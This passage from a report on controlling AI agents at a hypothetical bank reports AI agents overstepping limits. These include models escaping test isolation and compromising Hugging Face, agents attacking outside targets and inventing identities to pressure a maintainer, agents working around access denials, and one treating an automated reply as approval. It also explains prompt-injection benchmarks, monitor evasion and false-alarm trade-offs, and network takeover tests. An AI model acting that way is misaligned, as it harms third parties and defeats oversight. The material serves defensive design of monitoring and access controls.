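The Financial Stability Board's June draft suggested investigating staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, and JPMorgan also recommends studying patterns of approval and override. But a bank could hardly tell careful reviewers from careless ones by their approval rates if harmful cases are rare. If only three of Northmere's 800 cases are harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.6% of the 800, while a careless one would approve them all.

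Planting known errors provides better evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests inserting errors into an agent's output to check whether its supervisor notices them. Northmere could add 16 test payments a day, with safeguards so that none is sent. After 20 working days it would have 320 results, enough to compare detection rates between mornings and afternoons, and between new payees and large amounts. The tests would add only 2% to the workload.

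*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends rotating people between tasks and separating reviewers from anyone who benefits from an approval. A salesperson waiting for a commission shouldn't approve an agent's message to a client. The Financial Stability Board's draft adds that a bank could reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people relied less on AI advice when they had to make their own decision first. Explanations can increase over-reliance, and tend to reduce it only when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. Northmere could ask an investigator to record her own view of a money-laundering alert before she opens the compliance agent's recommendation. This would take longer, so the bank might reserve it for ambiguous alerts. HIIG, a German research institute, found in a case study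 of lending that human judgement was indispensable particularly in ambiguous cases.

### What automated monitoring does

Even with these improvements, most of Northmere's 40,000 daily actions would happen without a person watching. Other systems could instead do most of the monitoring and alert a person when something looks wrong. The Financial Stability Board calls one version of this "AI-in-the-loop" and expects it may become warranted as firms use more AI.

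Monitoring is meant to catch suspicious actions, or suspicious series of actions, that the authority checks described earlier allow an agent to take. It usually combines several methods.

A fixed rule on tool use can hold a payment that has the same payee and amount as one from the previous day, or alert staff if the customer-service agent opens more than ten files in one conversation. Such rules are cheap and an auditor can test them, but they catch only problems that someone anticipated.

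Anomaly detection software learns an agent's usual behaviour and flags departures from it. If Northmere's compliance agent normally opens 5 to 40 records per alert, opening 300 would stand out, though a complicated but genuine case could also require that many. A new version of the model may suddenly change the agent's behaviour, so the bank needs to supervise it more closely while establishing a new baseline.

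A second AI model can check the proposed action against the customer's request and the agent's earlier steps. It can detect that a refund doesn't answer a question about a fee, even without a rule for that case. The Asian Banker's article on the Board's draft notes that some securities regulators are themselves experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems, an approach known as "AI as a judge".

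If a warning is serious enough, the monitoring software can pause an action or the whole agent before anyone reviews the warning. This matters for an agent that can make hundreds of payments while its supervisor is away.

Banks are at an early stage of automating the oversight of agents. According to The Asian Banker, the Singaporean bank DBS has begun building an "agent control plane", central software for managing agents, into work such as preparing credit memos and serving customers. *Automating Agentic AI Governance for Banks*, by the consultancy Deloitte, goes further and proposes that AI "Risk Agents" make most of the risk decisions about proposed uses of agents and pass exceptional cases to human risk staff. Deloitte argues that manual assessment will become a bottleneck if firms want thousands of agents. It reports no test of whether the Risk Agents would judge well, so it offers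 banks a design to consider without evidence that it works.

### How well AI reviewers perform

The best available figures again come from Claude Code, which isn't a banking system. Its automated reviewer has two stages. The blog gu-log (2026) reports Anthropic's results:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that went too far | 6.6% | 17% |
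| Misses on 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed nearly all the false alarms but made the system miss more than twice as many real cases. A bank would face the same trade-off. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The newsletter Resilient Cyber quotes Anthropic's warning that the system does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

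A separate test produced much worse results. Its 128 scenarios varied in ambiguity, risk and potential damage, and involved tasks such as restarting a service or cleaning up old files. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the system missed 81% of the risky actions and raised false alarms on 19.8% of the safe ones. The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests used different actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that the reviewer may allow risky actions when the user's intention is unclear. Northmere would need to test a monitor on its own payments, alerts and orders, including ambiguous ones, before relying on any figure.

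Even when a monitor catches a bad action, the action can still go ahead if a person approves it. In a third group in Yan's experiment, a model reviewed the 18 actions and sent ten to the participant. The ten included all seven actions that were outside the task, but participants approved those seven 46.1% of the time.

### The problem of false alarms

Suppose Northmere buys a monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on only 1% of harmless ones. On a day with four harmful actions among 40,000:

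- true alerts: 4 × 0.90 = 3.6
- false alerts: 39,996 × 0.01 ≈ 400

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real, because harmful actions are rare and not because the monitor is unusually weak. This is called the base-rate problem. Checking the alerts at three minutes each would take about 20 hours a day, and staff would soon learn that most alerts are false alarms.

A monitor that catches 99% of harmful actions hardly helps, since it still raises 400 false alerts. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% helps much more, because false alerts fall to 40 and about one alert in 12 is real. However, this usually means missing more harmful actions, as with Claude Code's second stage.

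Northmere can get a better result by monitoring some actions more closely than others. Suppose again that the approval triggers pick out 800 actions, including three of the four harmful ones. The bank uses the sensitive monitor on those 800 and a less sensitive one on the other 39,200. The less sensitive monitor catches 60% of harmful actions and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

| | Harmful actions caught | False alerts |
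|---|---|---|
| Sensitive monitor on everything | 3.6 | 400 |
| Sensitive monitor on the 800 only | 2.7 | 8 |
| Less sensitive monitor on the rest | 0.6 | 39 |
| Both monitors together | 3.3 | 47 |

The combination catches slightly fewer harmful actions but cuts the checking time from 20 hours to about two and a half. The bank could use some of the time saved to examine the riskiest payments properly. These results depend on the triggers selecting the right actions. If they selected only one of the four harmful ones, the two monitors together would catch 2.7.

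The bank also has to avoid teaching reviewers to assume that an action is fine if the monitor raises no alert. *Trusting the Tool* describes errors of omission, in which people miss something because an automated aid didn't flag it. If employees still approve all 800 actions, the bank could keep the two checks more independent by hiding the monitor's result until the employees have decided.

### When the agent and its monitor make the same mistake

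The calculations so far assume that a monitor's errors are unrelated to the agent's. This probably overstates the monitor's effectiveness if both use the same model, because both may misread the same invoice, as a maker and checker could. The monitor might catch 90% of harmful actions in a general test but far fewer of this agent's.

If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, together they would miss 10 in every 1,000 if their errors were independent, and 100 if their errors were identical. To learn where its monitors fall between those numbers, a bank has to run both on the same cases and count how often they fail together, because testing each one alone doesn't show how much their errors overlap.

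Backslash Security, a security vendor, asks whether one model can guard another in Claude Code but reports no measurements. The Financial Stability Board's draft gives some indirect support for using two different models, advising that comparing one model's output with another's is most helpful when the second uses different data or methods.

Supporters of monitoring reply that a bank shouldn't depend on one AI reviewer. Misleading text in an invoice can't change how a fixed rule compares the account number with the supplier's saved details. An AI reviewer could use a model from another company and read the account history instead of the invoice. An employee could then check the few remaining cases. This reply is good if the layers use different information. But models from different companies can still share weaknesses, and an employee who sees only the agent's summary of the invoice depends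 on the agent as much as the monitor does.

Multiple layers of oversight help only if each layer can stop an action on its own. A second layer whose job is to dismiss alerts from the first reduces the workload but can only increase the number of misses.

### Suspending an agent automatically

If every alert from the sensitive monitor shut down Northmere's agents, they would stop about once every four minutes, nearly always for no reason. The response therefore needs to match the strength of the evidence. The Financial Stability Board's draft describes shutdown as a range, from a complete stop to a gradual return of the work to people. Northmere could use four steps:

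| What the monitor detects | Automatic response | Who can resume the work |
|---|---|---|
| One unusual action | Hold that action | A reviewer |
| Repeated refusals or holds in one job | Stop the job and pass it to an employee | The employee who takes over |
| Far more activity than usual | Remove the agent's power to change anything | The agent's owner |
| Signs of an attack, or a failure of the monitor | Disable the agent's login and hold its queued actions | The owner and security staff together |

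The second step is useful because an agent may try another route when a user denies permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to do this. Claude Code's automated reviewer eventually asks the user to step in if the agent keeps attempting blocked actions. At Northmere, an employee's refusal should apply to the payment itself, whichever tool the agent tries next.

Suspending an agent can also cause harm. Customers may miss bill payments if the payments agent stops at 4 p.m. on a Friday. Stopping the trading agent halfway through a pair of trades could leave the bank with a risk that the second trade would have offset. The software should therefore block new orders and immediately call a trader to handle the existing ones. JPMorgan suggests assessing whether an agent can avoid making an error worse through repeated attempts, return to a known safe state and hand its work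 to a person.

That person has to know how to do the work. If Northmere's agents handle every routine payment for two years, the staff who take over on the Friday may never have processed one by hand. The bank could suspend the agent for a few hours every quarter, at a quiet time, and measure how long the queue gets.

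## Does limited access contain an agent that is deceived or exceeds its instructions?

Supporters of a bank's existing controls expect a narrow role to contain an agent that misbehaves. Those who want checks on every task think a role is too broad and that access has to be limited to the current task. Supporters of human approval doubt that any limit is enough, because an agent can do harm with the access it needs for its work. Who is right depends a good deal on why the agent misbehaves.

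Suppose a customer asks Northmere to pay her $180 electricity bill and money goes out that she didn't mean to send. There are at least three possible causes:

- A fraudster deceived the agent with text hidden in the bill.
- The agent exceeded its instructions. Nobody tricked it, but it found that her water bill was also due and paid that too.
- The agent made an honest error, such as reading $180 as $1,800.

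Limits on access work differently against fraud, agents that exceed their instructions, and honest errors. A fraudster who deceives an agent picks the most profitable action its permissions allow, and can try again if that fails. An agent that exceeds its instructions may try another route when a system refuses its request. An honest error usually stays close to the intended action, with the right tool and the right customer, and permissions are least likely to block errors of that kind.

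### When text deceives the agent

Much of the research on prompt injection uses *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 97 simulated jobs and 629 security tests. Each test pairs a job with an attacker's goal. In online banking, one of the four settings, the agent has 11 tools and 16 jobs, such as paying a bill saved in a file. The attacker has nine goals, such as sending as much money as possible to his own account. Software inspects the simulated accounts afterwards to see whether the attack worked.

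Even without an attacker, the models of the time completed fewer than 66% of the jobs. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of the tests when the attacker knew the names of the user and the model. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's job as well.

One of the most effective defences resembled least privilege. The model had to choose the tools it needed before reading any outside text, and it could use no others. The attack success rate fell to 7.5%. The defence worked well when the job only required reading and the attacker needed the agent to send or change something.

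But in 17% of the tests, the tools required for the job were also enough to carry out the attack. For example, an agent that has to pay a bill must keep the payment tool. Removing tools can't help in that case, but limiting the payee and amount can. Debenedetti and colleagues add that the defence fails when the agent can't tell in advance which tools it will need, as in many money-laundering investigations.

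*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) runs these banking jobs on 13 models from six providers. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) uses them to study leaks of personal data that an agent reads while working, a different harm that a cap on payments does not prevent.

AgentDojo's banking tasks are ones that a customer with a current account would do. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests work done inside financial firms, such as reviewing international transfers and analysing suspicious transactions. It has 31 simulated workflows built from real regulatory cases, with databases the agent can change and permission checks it must pass. The workflows contain 107 known weaknesses. Each weakness is tested with eight kinds of attack, for a total of 856 attacks, and 107 legitimate requests test for false alarms.

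Yang and colleagues ran the attacks on ten models, none of which is still its developer's latest. The table shows the attacks' success rates against five of them in the areas closest to the work of Northmere's agents.

| Model | All attacks | Payments | Compliance and money laundering | Securities | Weaknesses that at least one attack exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 41.1% | 52.1% | 53.7% | 86.0% |
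| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 34.8% | 25.0% | 52.2% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 21.4% | 34.9% | 19.9% | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 6.2% | 14.1% | 2.9% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 8.9% | 11.5% | 2.9% | 26.2% |

The last column is the most worrying for a bank, because a real attacker can keep trying. Only 6.7% of the attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded, but for more than a quarter of the weaknesses, at least one of the eight kinds of attack worked.

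Tighter permissions would probably have stopped only a minority of these attacks. Bypassed permission checks account for 18% of the weaknesses. Compliance violations and fraudulent approvals make up 63%, and many of those involve an agent making a bad decision with powers it is supposed to have. A bank could prevent this kind of fraud by not letting a lending agent approve loans, but then it couldn't use the agent for that work.

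FinVault puts its attacks in the user's own request, so it tests how agents handle a dishonest customer more than a doctored invoice. It measures attacks and false alarms, but not how much legitimate work the agents completed. That omission matters because Yang and colleagues attribute the Claude models' low rates partly to asking for clarification instead of acting on ambiguous requests, which protects the bank but may leave jobs unfinished.

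The best of three separate models that screen for attacks, Meta's LLaMA Guard 4, detected only 61.1% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 29.9% of the legitimate requests. *FinHarness* (2026) describes a newer defence for finance agents, but every test uses gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so even good results would be hard to apply to the agents a bank would buy now.

The newest models are much harder to deceive, at least in tests that their developers publish. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, resisted 99.79% of attacks in OpenAI's own test of instructions planted in outside content, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, used 1,810 attacks, whose aims included data theft and unauthorised financial transactions. An attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario had an estimated 8.5%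 chance of succeeding at least once against Astra, compared with 27.0% against Sol.

A small failure rate still matters if attempts are cheap. Suppose a fraudster sends Northmere 500 doctored bills and each has a 0.21% chance of deceiving the agent:

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.9979^500 ≈ 65%

The 65% figure assumes that the attempts are independent and that OpenAI's rate would hold for a bank's documents, and neither is certain. A payment cap wouldn't change that figure, but it would reduce the loss. On average, about one attempt would succeed (500 × 0.0021 = 1.05), which would cost about $52,500 if the agent could send $50,000 each time and $525 if it could send only $500.

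### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Limits on access leave the underlying weakness in place, since the same model reads the untrusted text and chooses the next action. Some designs separate these two jobs. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and a different group of colleagues proposed in 2025. It uses two models and some ordinary software, as *CaMeLoT* (2026), a follow-up, explains. Applied to the electricity bill, it would work like this:

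1. The first model receives only the customer's request. It writes a plan in the form of a short program: read the bill, extract the amount and the account number, prepare the payment.
2. The second model reads the bill and extracts those values. It has no tools, and it can't send instructions back to the first model.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. It labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
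4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the values and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

Hidden text in the bill therefore can't add a step to the plan. If the plan doesn't include changing the customer's phone number, nothing in the bill can make the agent change it. This guarantee is stronger than one that relies on training the model well, because it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

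The bill can still contain false values. If it lists the fraudster's account number, the plan as written would pay the fraudster. The labels are meant to prevent this. Northmere's policy could require the account number to come from the customer's saved payees or from something she typed, so the software would block a payment to an account number taken from an email. This would enforce the rule that a task limit must come from a source the agent can't influence. But if the policy accepts the amount from the bill, a false bill for $480 will get through unless the customer confirms the figure.

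*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes a similar point about confidential data. An agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a few permitted ways to send data out, can still leak data by email if email is one of them. CaMeL can also check where the email's contents came from before the agent sends it.

The original 2025 paper reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's jobs, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes this performance as comparable and reports that CaMeL eliminates nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks. If Northmere's jobs were similar, staff would have to finish about seven more in every hundred. That seems acceptable for payments. Investigations would probably suffer more, because the compliance agent decides what to do next by reading what it has just found, and CaMeL works by preventing that.

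The guarantee also depends on the policies, which someone has to write. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that CaMeL's plans, which are written in a restricted form of Python, remain difficult to analyse before they run. *CaMeLoT* proposes writing rules about the order of events in temporal logic, a formal notation, so that software can verify a plan in advance.

Even perfect policies against planted instructions leave two problems. If the first model plans a refund that nobody requested, the interpreter will carry it out unless another rule forbids it. An attacker also may not need the agent to take any extra steps. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing that causes an agent to recommend that hotel. In a bank, a customer might word an explanation for a series of cash deposits to get the compliance agent to wrongly recommend closing the alert, even though the agent called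 the right tools in the right order.

### When the agent exceeds its instructions

OpenAI also tested what its models do when nobody is attacking them. It put them in simulated workplaces with email, web browsers and sales software, and gave them ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, an instruction that tells the model when to stop and ask for the user's approval.

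| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

OpenAI designed these jobs to provoke mistakes, so the rates don't predict how often an agent would misbehave in ordinary work. The comparison between columns is more useful. Asking for confirmation made a large difference to Sol but a small one to Astra, and it did not reduce Astra's data leaks. This policy is weaker than a hold that the payment system applies, because it is only an instruction.

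The tighter the permissions, the more often an agent is refused access, and some agents try to get around the refusal. In another of OpenAI's tests, after the agent had just run into a barrier such as an access-denied error, Sol looked for another way to do the job in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the jobs were low-stakes, and OpenAI left out system-level controls that might have stopped the workarounds. But a bank that tightens access to one tool could push the agent toward a less restricted one, such as the overnight folder of payment files, which bypasses the gateway.

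Several incidents outside banking in 2026 were far more serious. The best known is the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that models in an internal cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. An internal research model was mainly responsible, and the models were running with reduced safeguards.

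OpenAI argues in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. Even if so, detection helps only if someone acts on it, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed the incident at OpenAI's request, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of the earlier weeks therefore rests largely on OpenAI's own investigation.

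The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

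AISI had deliberately left the internet open so that the agents could download tools. They therefore didn't need to escape the sandbox to get online, and AISI found that none of them tried. According to OpenAI's account of the tests, the instructions identified the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they couldn't, but did not explain how they could use the internet. This case is fairly good evidence for limiting access, since finer controls on the internet connection, which AISI is now adding, could have blocked most of what happened.

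In September AISI recreated this kind of behaviour in a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that 29.2% of Astra's runs included a complete out-of-scope attack on simulated software suppliers. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack. Astra still completed some of these attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope. The main limitation is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

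These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's finding that Astra exceeds its instructions less often than Sol. However, the two sets of tests used different tasks, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. A bank could reasonably conclude that a model's good record in office work is weak evidence of how it will behave under other conditions.

In the simulation, Astra often asked for permission before it attacked and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Northmere should therefore require an employee or customer to record approval in the payment system, rather than let the agent infer it from a message.

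The same article mentions that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files. The article doesn't describe the agent's job or instructions, so the case is weak evidence about why agents exceed their limits. But it shows that an agent can access a public body's records even if that body never deployed it.

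A bank's agents work under very different conditions. A bank does not ask a payments agent to hack a network, and has no reason to give it hacking tools, an open internet connection or a model with its safety filters removed. The AISI and OpenAI exercises were also extremely difficult, and AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. But a bank's agents hold valid logins to real accounts and may run for years. With 40,000 actions a day, Northmere would eventually see behaviour too rare to appear in 122 runs.

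The Hugging Face attack also raises doubt about whether limits on access will hold if an agent sets out to break them. AISI published a test of this in December, described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI built a simulated company network with separate zones, encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators, then told models to take control of the most protected zone. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

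The models were following instructions, so this measures their ability to take over a network, not their inclination to do so. The network also had no security staff watching it, lacked some recent patches and had a configuration error that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A bank's network should be harder to take over, but a login that limits an agent to one database works only if the software that checks it is secure. It would be sensible for Northmere to keep that software, the passwords and the logs on systems its agents can't reach over the network.

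### When the agent makes an honest error

Security tests are less informative about unintentional errors because most of them focus on attackers. Even OpenAI's workplace tests count outcomes but not their causes. They include tasks with similar-looking resources, so some of the unauthorised transactions in the table may come from an agent that confused two items, and others from an agent that did more than it was asked to do.

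Access limits catch errors that are large or strange. A $500 cap would stop an agent from paying $1,800 on a $180 bill. A limit of exactly $180 would also stop it, if the customer supplied that figure and the agent didn't take it from its own reading of the bill.

Access limits don't stop plausible errors. If the customer has two saved payees called Sam, paying the wrong one is within her authority and the agent's, and perhaps within the task's. The trading agent might propose buying 1,000 shares, a normal quantity at a normal price, when the trader wanted to sell them. The compliance agent's most damaging mistake is to recommend that the bank close a genuine money-laundering alert, and it can do this by changing only the wording of a recommendation.

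Too little access can cause errors. An agent that can read only today's bill can't tell that the customer paid the same one yesterday. Northmere would do better to let the payments agent read that customer's recent payments, despite some added privacy risk, than to minimize its access and rely on someone else to notice the duplicate.

Other controls suit these mistakes better. The customer can confirm "Sam Okafor, account ending 4471" instead of "Sam". Software can compare each payment with earlier ones, and the trading system can ask the trader to choose "buy" or "sell" separately. A short delay before the money leaves gives the customer time to spot a mistake. This helps more with mistakes than with fraud, because when the payment is a mistake, no fraudster is influencing her.

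### Incidents at financial firms

There seems to be no well-documented public case of a bank losing money or data because its own AI agent was deceived or exceeded its instructions. The News International's *US banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents*, which relays a Reuters report from November, says that incidents like the one at Hugging Face have not affected any banks so far. The closest evidence is still the life insurer's tests that the Financial Stability Board described.

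This is only mildly reassuring, because banks rarely publish small losses, and a wrong payment by an agent may appear in the records as an ordinary processing error. Most banks that use agents also restrict the agents' autonomy, so there may have been few opportunities for a serious failure.

Banks have still reacted to the incidents elsewhere. According to The News International, some American banks now limit how long their agents can work, block them from passwords and activity records, and separate them from critical systems. Banks are also studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's login. These measures address agents that look for ways around their limits, behavior that a conventional access review wouldn't catch.

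The publicly known cases involve agents that customers brought in themselves. In October, several large American banks confirmed that they were blocking outside agents from customers' accounts. Some customers had given an agent their username and password. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* reports that some agents appeared to attempt actions beyond what the customer had asked for, but that no customer losses had been confirmed. Morgan Stanley told reporters that it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. The claims that agents exceeded their instructions come from unnamed sources, and nobody has published enough detail to establish whether an agent overreached, made a mistake or did something the customer had requested and forgotten.

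An agent with a customer's password can do everything the customer can, and the bank can't easily tell which of them is logged in. NDTV's *Top US Banks Block AI Agents As Bots Access Customer Accounts* quotes no bank that considers transactions made this way clearly unauthorised, and a person in the industry pointed out that the customer had shared the login voluntarily. Some firms are responding by offering agents narrower access. The brokerage Charles Schwab is building a connection that lets outside agents retrieve balances and do research but not move money, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. That would prevent unwanted transfers through the connection, whatever their cause, but it wouldn't stop an agent from passing the customer's balance to someone else.

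### What narrow access can and can't do

| Failure | Narrow access prevents | It only makes smaller | Another control has to deal with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived by text | Actions that need a tool, account or payee outside the job | Theft or leaks through tools and data that the job requires | False amounts, corrupted summaries and bad recommendations |
| Exceeds its instructions | Actions that every available route blocks | Unrequested actions within the limits, such as small refunds | Attempts to break or bypass the limits |
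| Honest error | Payments or orders large enough to hit a limit | Wrong amounts below the limit | Plausible mistakes, such as the wrong Sam or a duplicate bill |

The evidence for limiting an agent's access by task rather than by role is strongest when the agent is deceived, because an attacker will use whatever access the role allows. AgentDojo's results support this, though they come from old models and simulated jobs. For an agent that exceeds its instructions, the limit has to cover every way of getting the same result, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the software that enforces it. A bank's existing security staff are well placed to set these limits and protect that software.

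In the last column, supporters of human approval have the better argument, provided the reviewer sees the original documents as well as the agent's summary.

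## Can agents that are each limited together cross a forbidden line?

Roles, task limits and approvals each apply to one agent or one action, but some banking rules apply to combinations of agents and actions. Inside information must not reach the trading desk by any route, and maker-checker works only if the checker is independent of the maker. Northmere could set every agent's permissions correctly and still break such a rule.

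*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) formalizes the problem. Even if each agent in a sequence reveals only a little about the secrets it holds, the whole sequence can reveal much more, because each agent reuses and transforms the previous agent's output. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, describes disclosure through combination as the outcome that controls on single steps address least.

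### The delayed payment

Northmere's compliance agent finds that a customer's transfers look like money laundering. It proposes a suspicious activity report (SAR), which an employee approves and files. The agent also places a temporary hold on the customer's latest payment, as its permissions allow. The payment system requires a reason for every hold, so the agent enters "SAR filed, awaiting review". Two days later, the customer asks why the money hasn't arrived. The customer-service agent can't open compliance files, but it can read her payments, including the reason for the hold. When it tells her the reason, the bank breaks the law that keeps these reports secret.

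Both agents stayed within their permissions. The compliance agent sent nothing to another agent, and the customer-service agent read only the account of the customer who had logged in. Checking authority at each delegation wouldn't have helped, because the agents were doing separate jobs with separate delegation chains. The employee approved a correct report, and nobody reviews a routine answer about a late payment.

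Deleting the note only partly solves the problem. The customer could still ask whether she has enough money, whether the payee's details are wrong and whether the fraud team needs to speak to her. If the agent truthfully rules out each explanation, she may guess the one that remains. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) calls this compositional privacy leakage and tests it in scenarios where no single agent has enough information to reveal the secret, so the questioner has to combine harmless answers from several agents.

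An agent can usually keep information from a customer when it also has the rule that forbids disclosure. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) built a simulated retail bank and tested four downloadable models on 156 cases, using five variations of the software around each model, for a total of 3,120 conversations. In the cases about screening transfers, an agent that found a match had to hold the transfer and report it without telling the customer about either action. Agents given the bank's full manual handled at least 98% of these cases correctly, compared with 90% when they had to search for the relevant rule.

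But each of Huyut's agents worked alone and found the match itself. Northmere's customer-service agent sees only a note in a payment record, and nothing marks the note as secret. The compliance agent may also fail to consider who else can read what it writes. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that the agents it studied did not reliably keep track of who could see which channels.

It is still safer to keep the reason out of everything the agent can read and to explain every delay in the same neutral words. *Provable Authority* (2026), an untested design for sharing decisions between organisations, would pass on a neutral result such as "Hold: manual review required" and leave the explanation in a restricted system. The drawback is that customers whose delays don't involve a report get a vaguer answer than the bank could have given them. If the bank held 500 payments a month and ten of them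 involved a report, this would affect 490 customers.

### The merger summary

Alder Foods, a client of Northmere, secretly plans to buy Birch Foods. The orchestrator normally can't read merger files, but the bank makes an exception so that the orchestrator can brief the team advising Alder. It saves a short summary of the files in a memory that all five agents can search. A trader then asks the trading agent about Birch's shares. The trading agent can't open merger files, but its search returns the summary, and it proposes buying the shares. If the trader approves, the bank may be trading on inside information.

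In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), Brewer and Nash studied a similar problem among human analysts. "Chinese Wall" is an older name for an information barrier. Their model groups all the confidential files about one company into a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies into a conflict class. In their example, Oil Company A and Oil Company B belong to one class and Bank A belongs to another.

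Under the read rule, an analyst may open a file if she has already opened files about the same company, or if she has opened nothing in that company's conflict class. A new analyst can therefore start with any company. Once she has read Oil Company A's files, she can still read Bank A's but not Oil Company B's. An ordinary role can't express this rule because it lists what someone may open regardless of what she has already read.

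Two analysts could get around the read rule without either of them breaking it. One could read Oil Company A's files and copy a fact into Bank A's files, where the other, who also works on Oil Company B, could find it. Brewer and Nash therefore add a write rule, under which a person may write to a dataset only if the read rule lets her open it and she can't read confidential files in any other dataset. Information disguised well enough to hide which company it concerns is exempt.

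The merger summary uses the same loophole. The orchestrator is like the first analyst, the shared memory is like Bank A's files, and the trading agent is like the second analyst. Northmere could adapt the model by putting the merger papers and the trading of Alder and Birch shares in one conflict class, so that access to either rules out the other. This would work only if the bank tracked the information as well as the agents:

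| Step | History kept for each agent | History that follows the information |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator reads the merger papers | Orchestrator: merger papers | Orchestrator: merger papers |
| It saves a summary | Summary: no history | Summary: merger papers |
| The trading agent reads the summary | Trading agent: shared memory | Trading agent: merger papers |
| It proposes an order for Birch shares | Northmere allows the order | Northmere blocks the order |

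Brewer and Nash point out that if the bank kept a separate history for each program an analyst used, she could read Oil Company A's files through one program and Oil Company B's through another. This mistake is easier to make with agents because a bank can start a new copy of an agent in seconds, with an empty history. The history therefore has to stay attached to the summary and all its copies, and pass to any agent that reads any of them.

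Banks already keep track of which employees have learned about confidential deals. When someone on the trading side has to learn about a deal, the compliance department records her name and restricts her trading. She also knows that the information is secret. But an agent that finds an unlabelled paragraph in a search index may have no way to tell where it came from, so the software has to record what the agent has read automatically.

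The write rule is burdensome. *On the Chinese Wall Model* (Kessler, 1992) points out that it lets a user write to only one object, and only early in the system's life. An orchestrator that collected results from several departments would soon be unable to save its work. The read rule is less burdensome, at least for agents, because a conflict class with five companies needs at least five analysts, and five copies of an agent cost much less than five salaries.

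The exemption for disguised information is of limited help because Brewer and Nash assume that effective disguise is possible and set aside the problem of readers working out the source. A trader who knows Northmere's clients might still identify Alder from a summary that mentions only "a food company considering a smaller rival".

### How much agents tell each other

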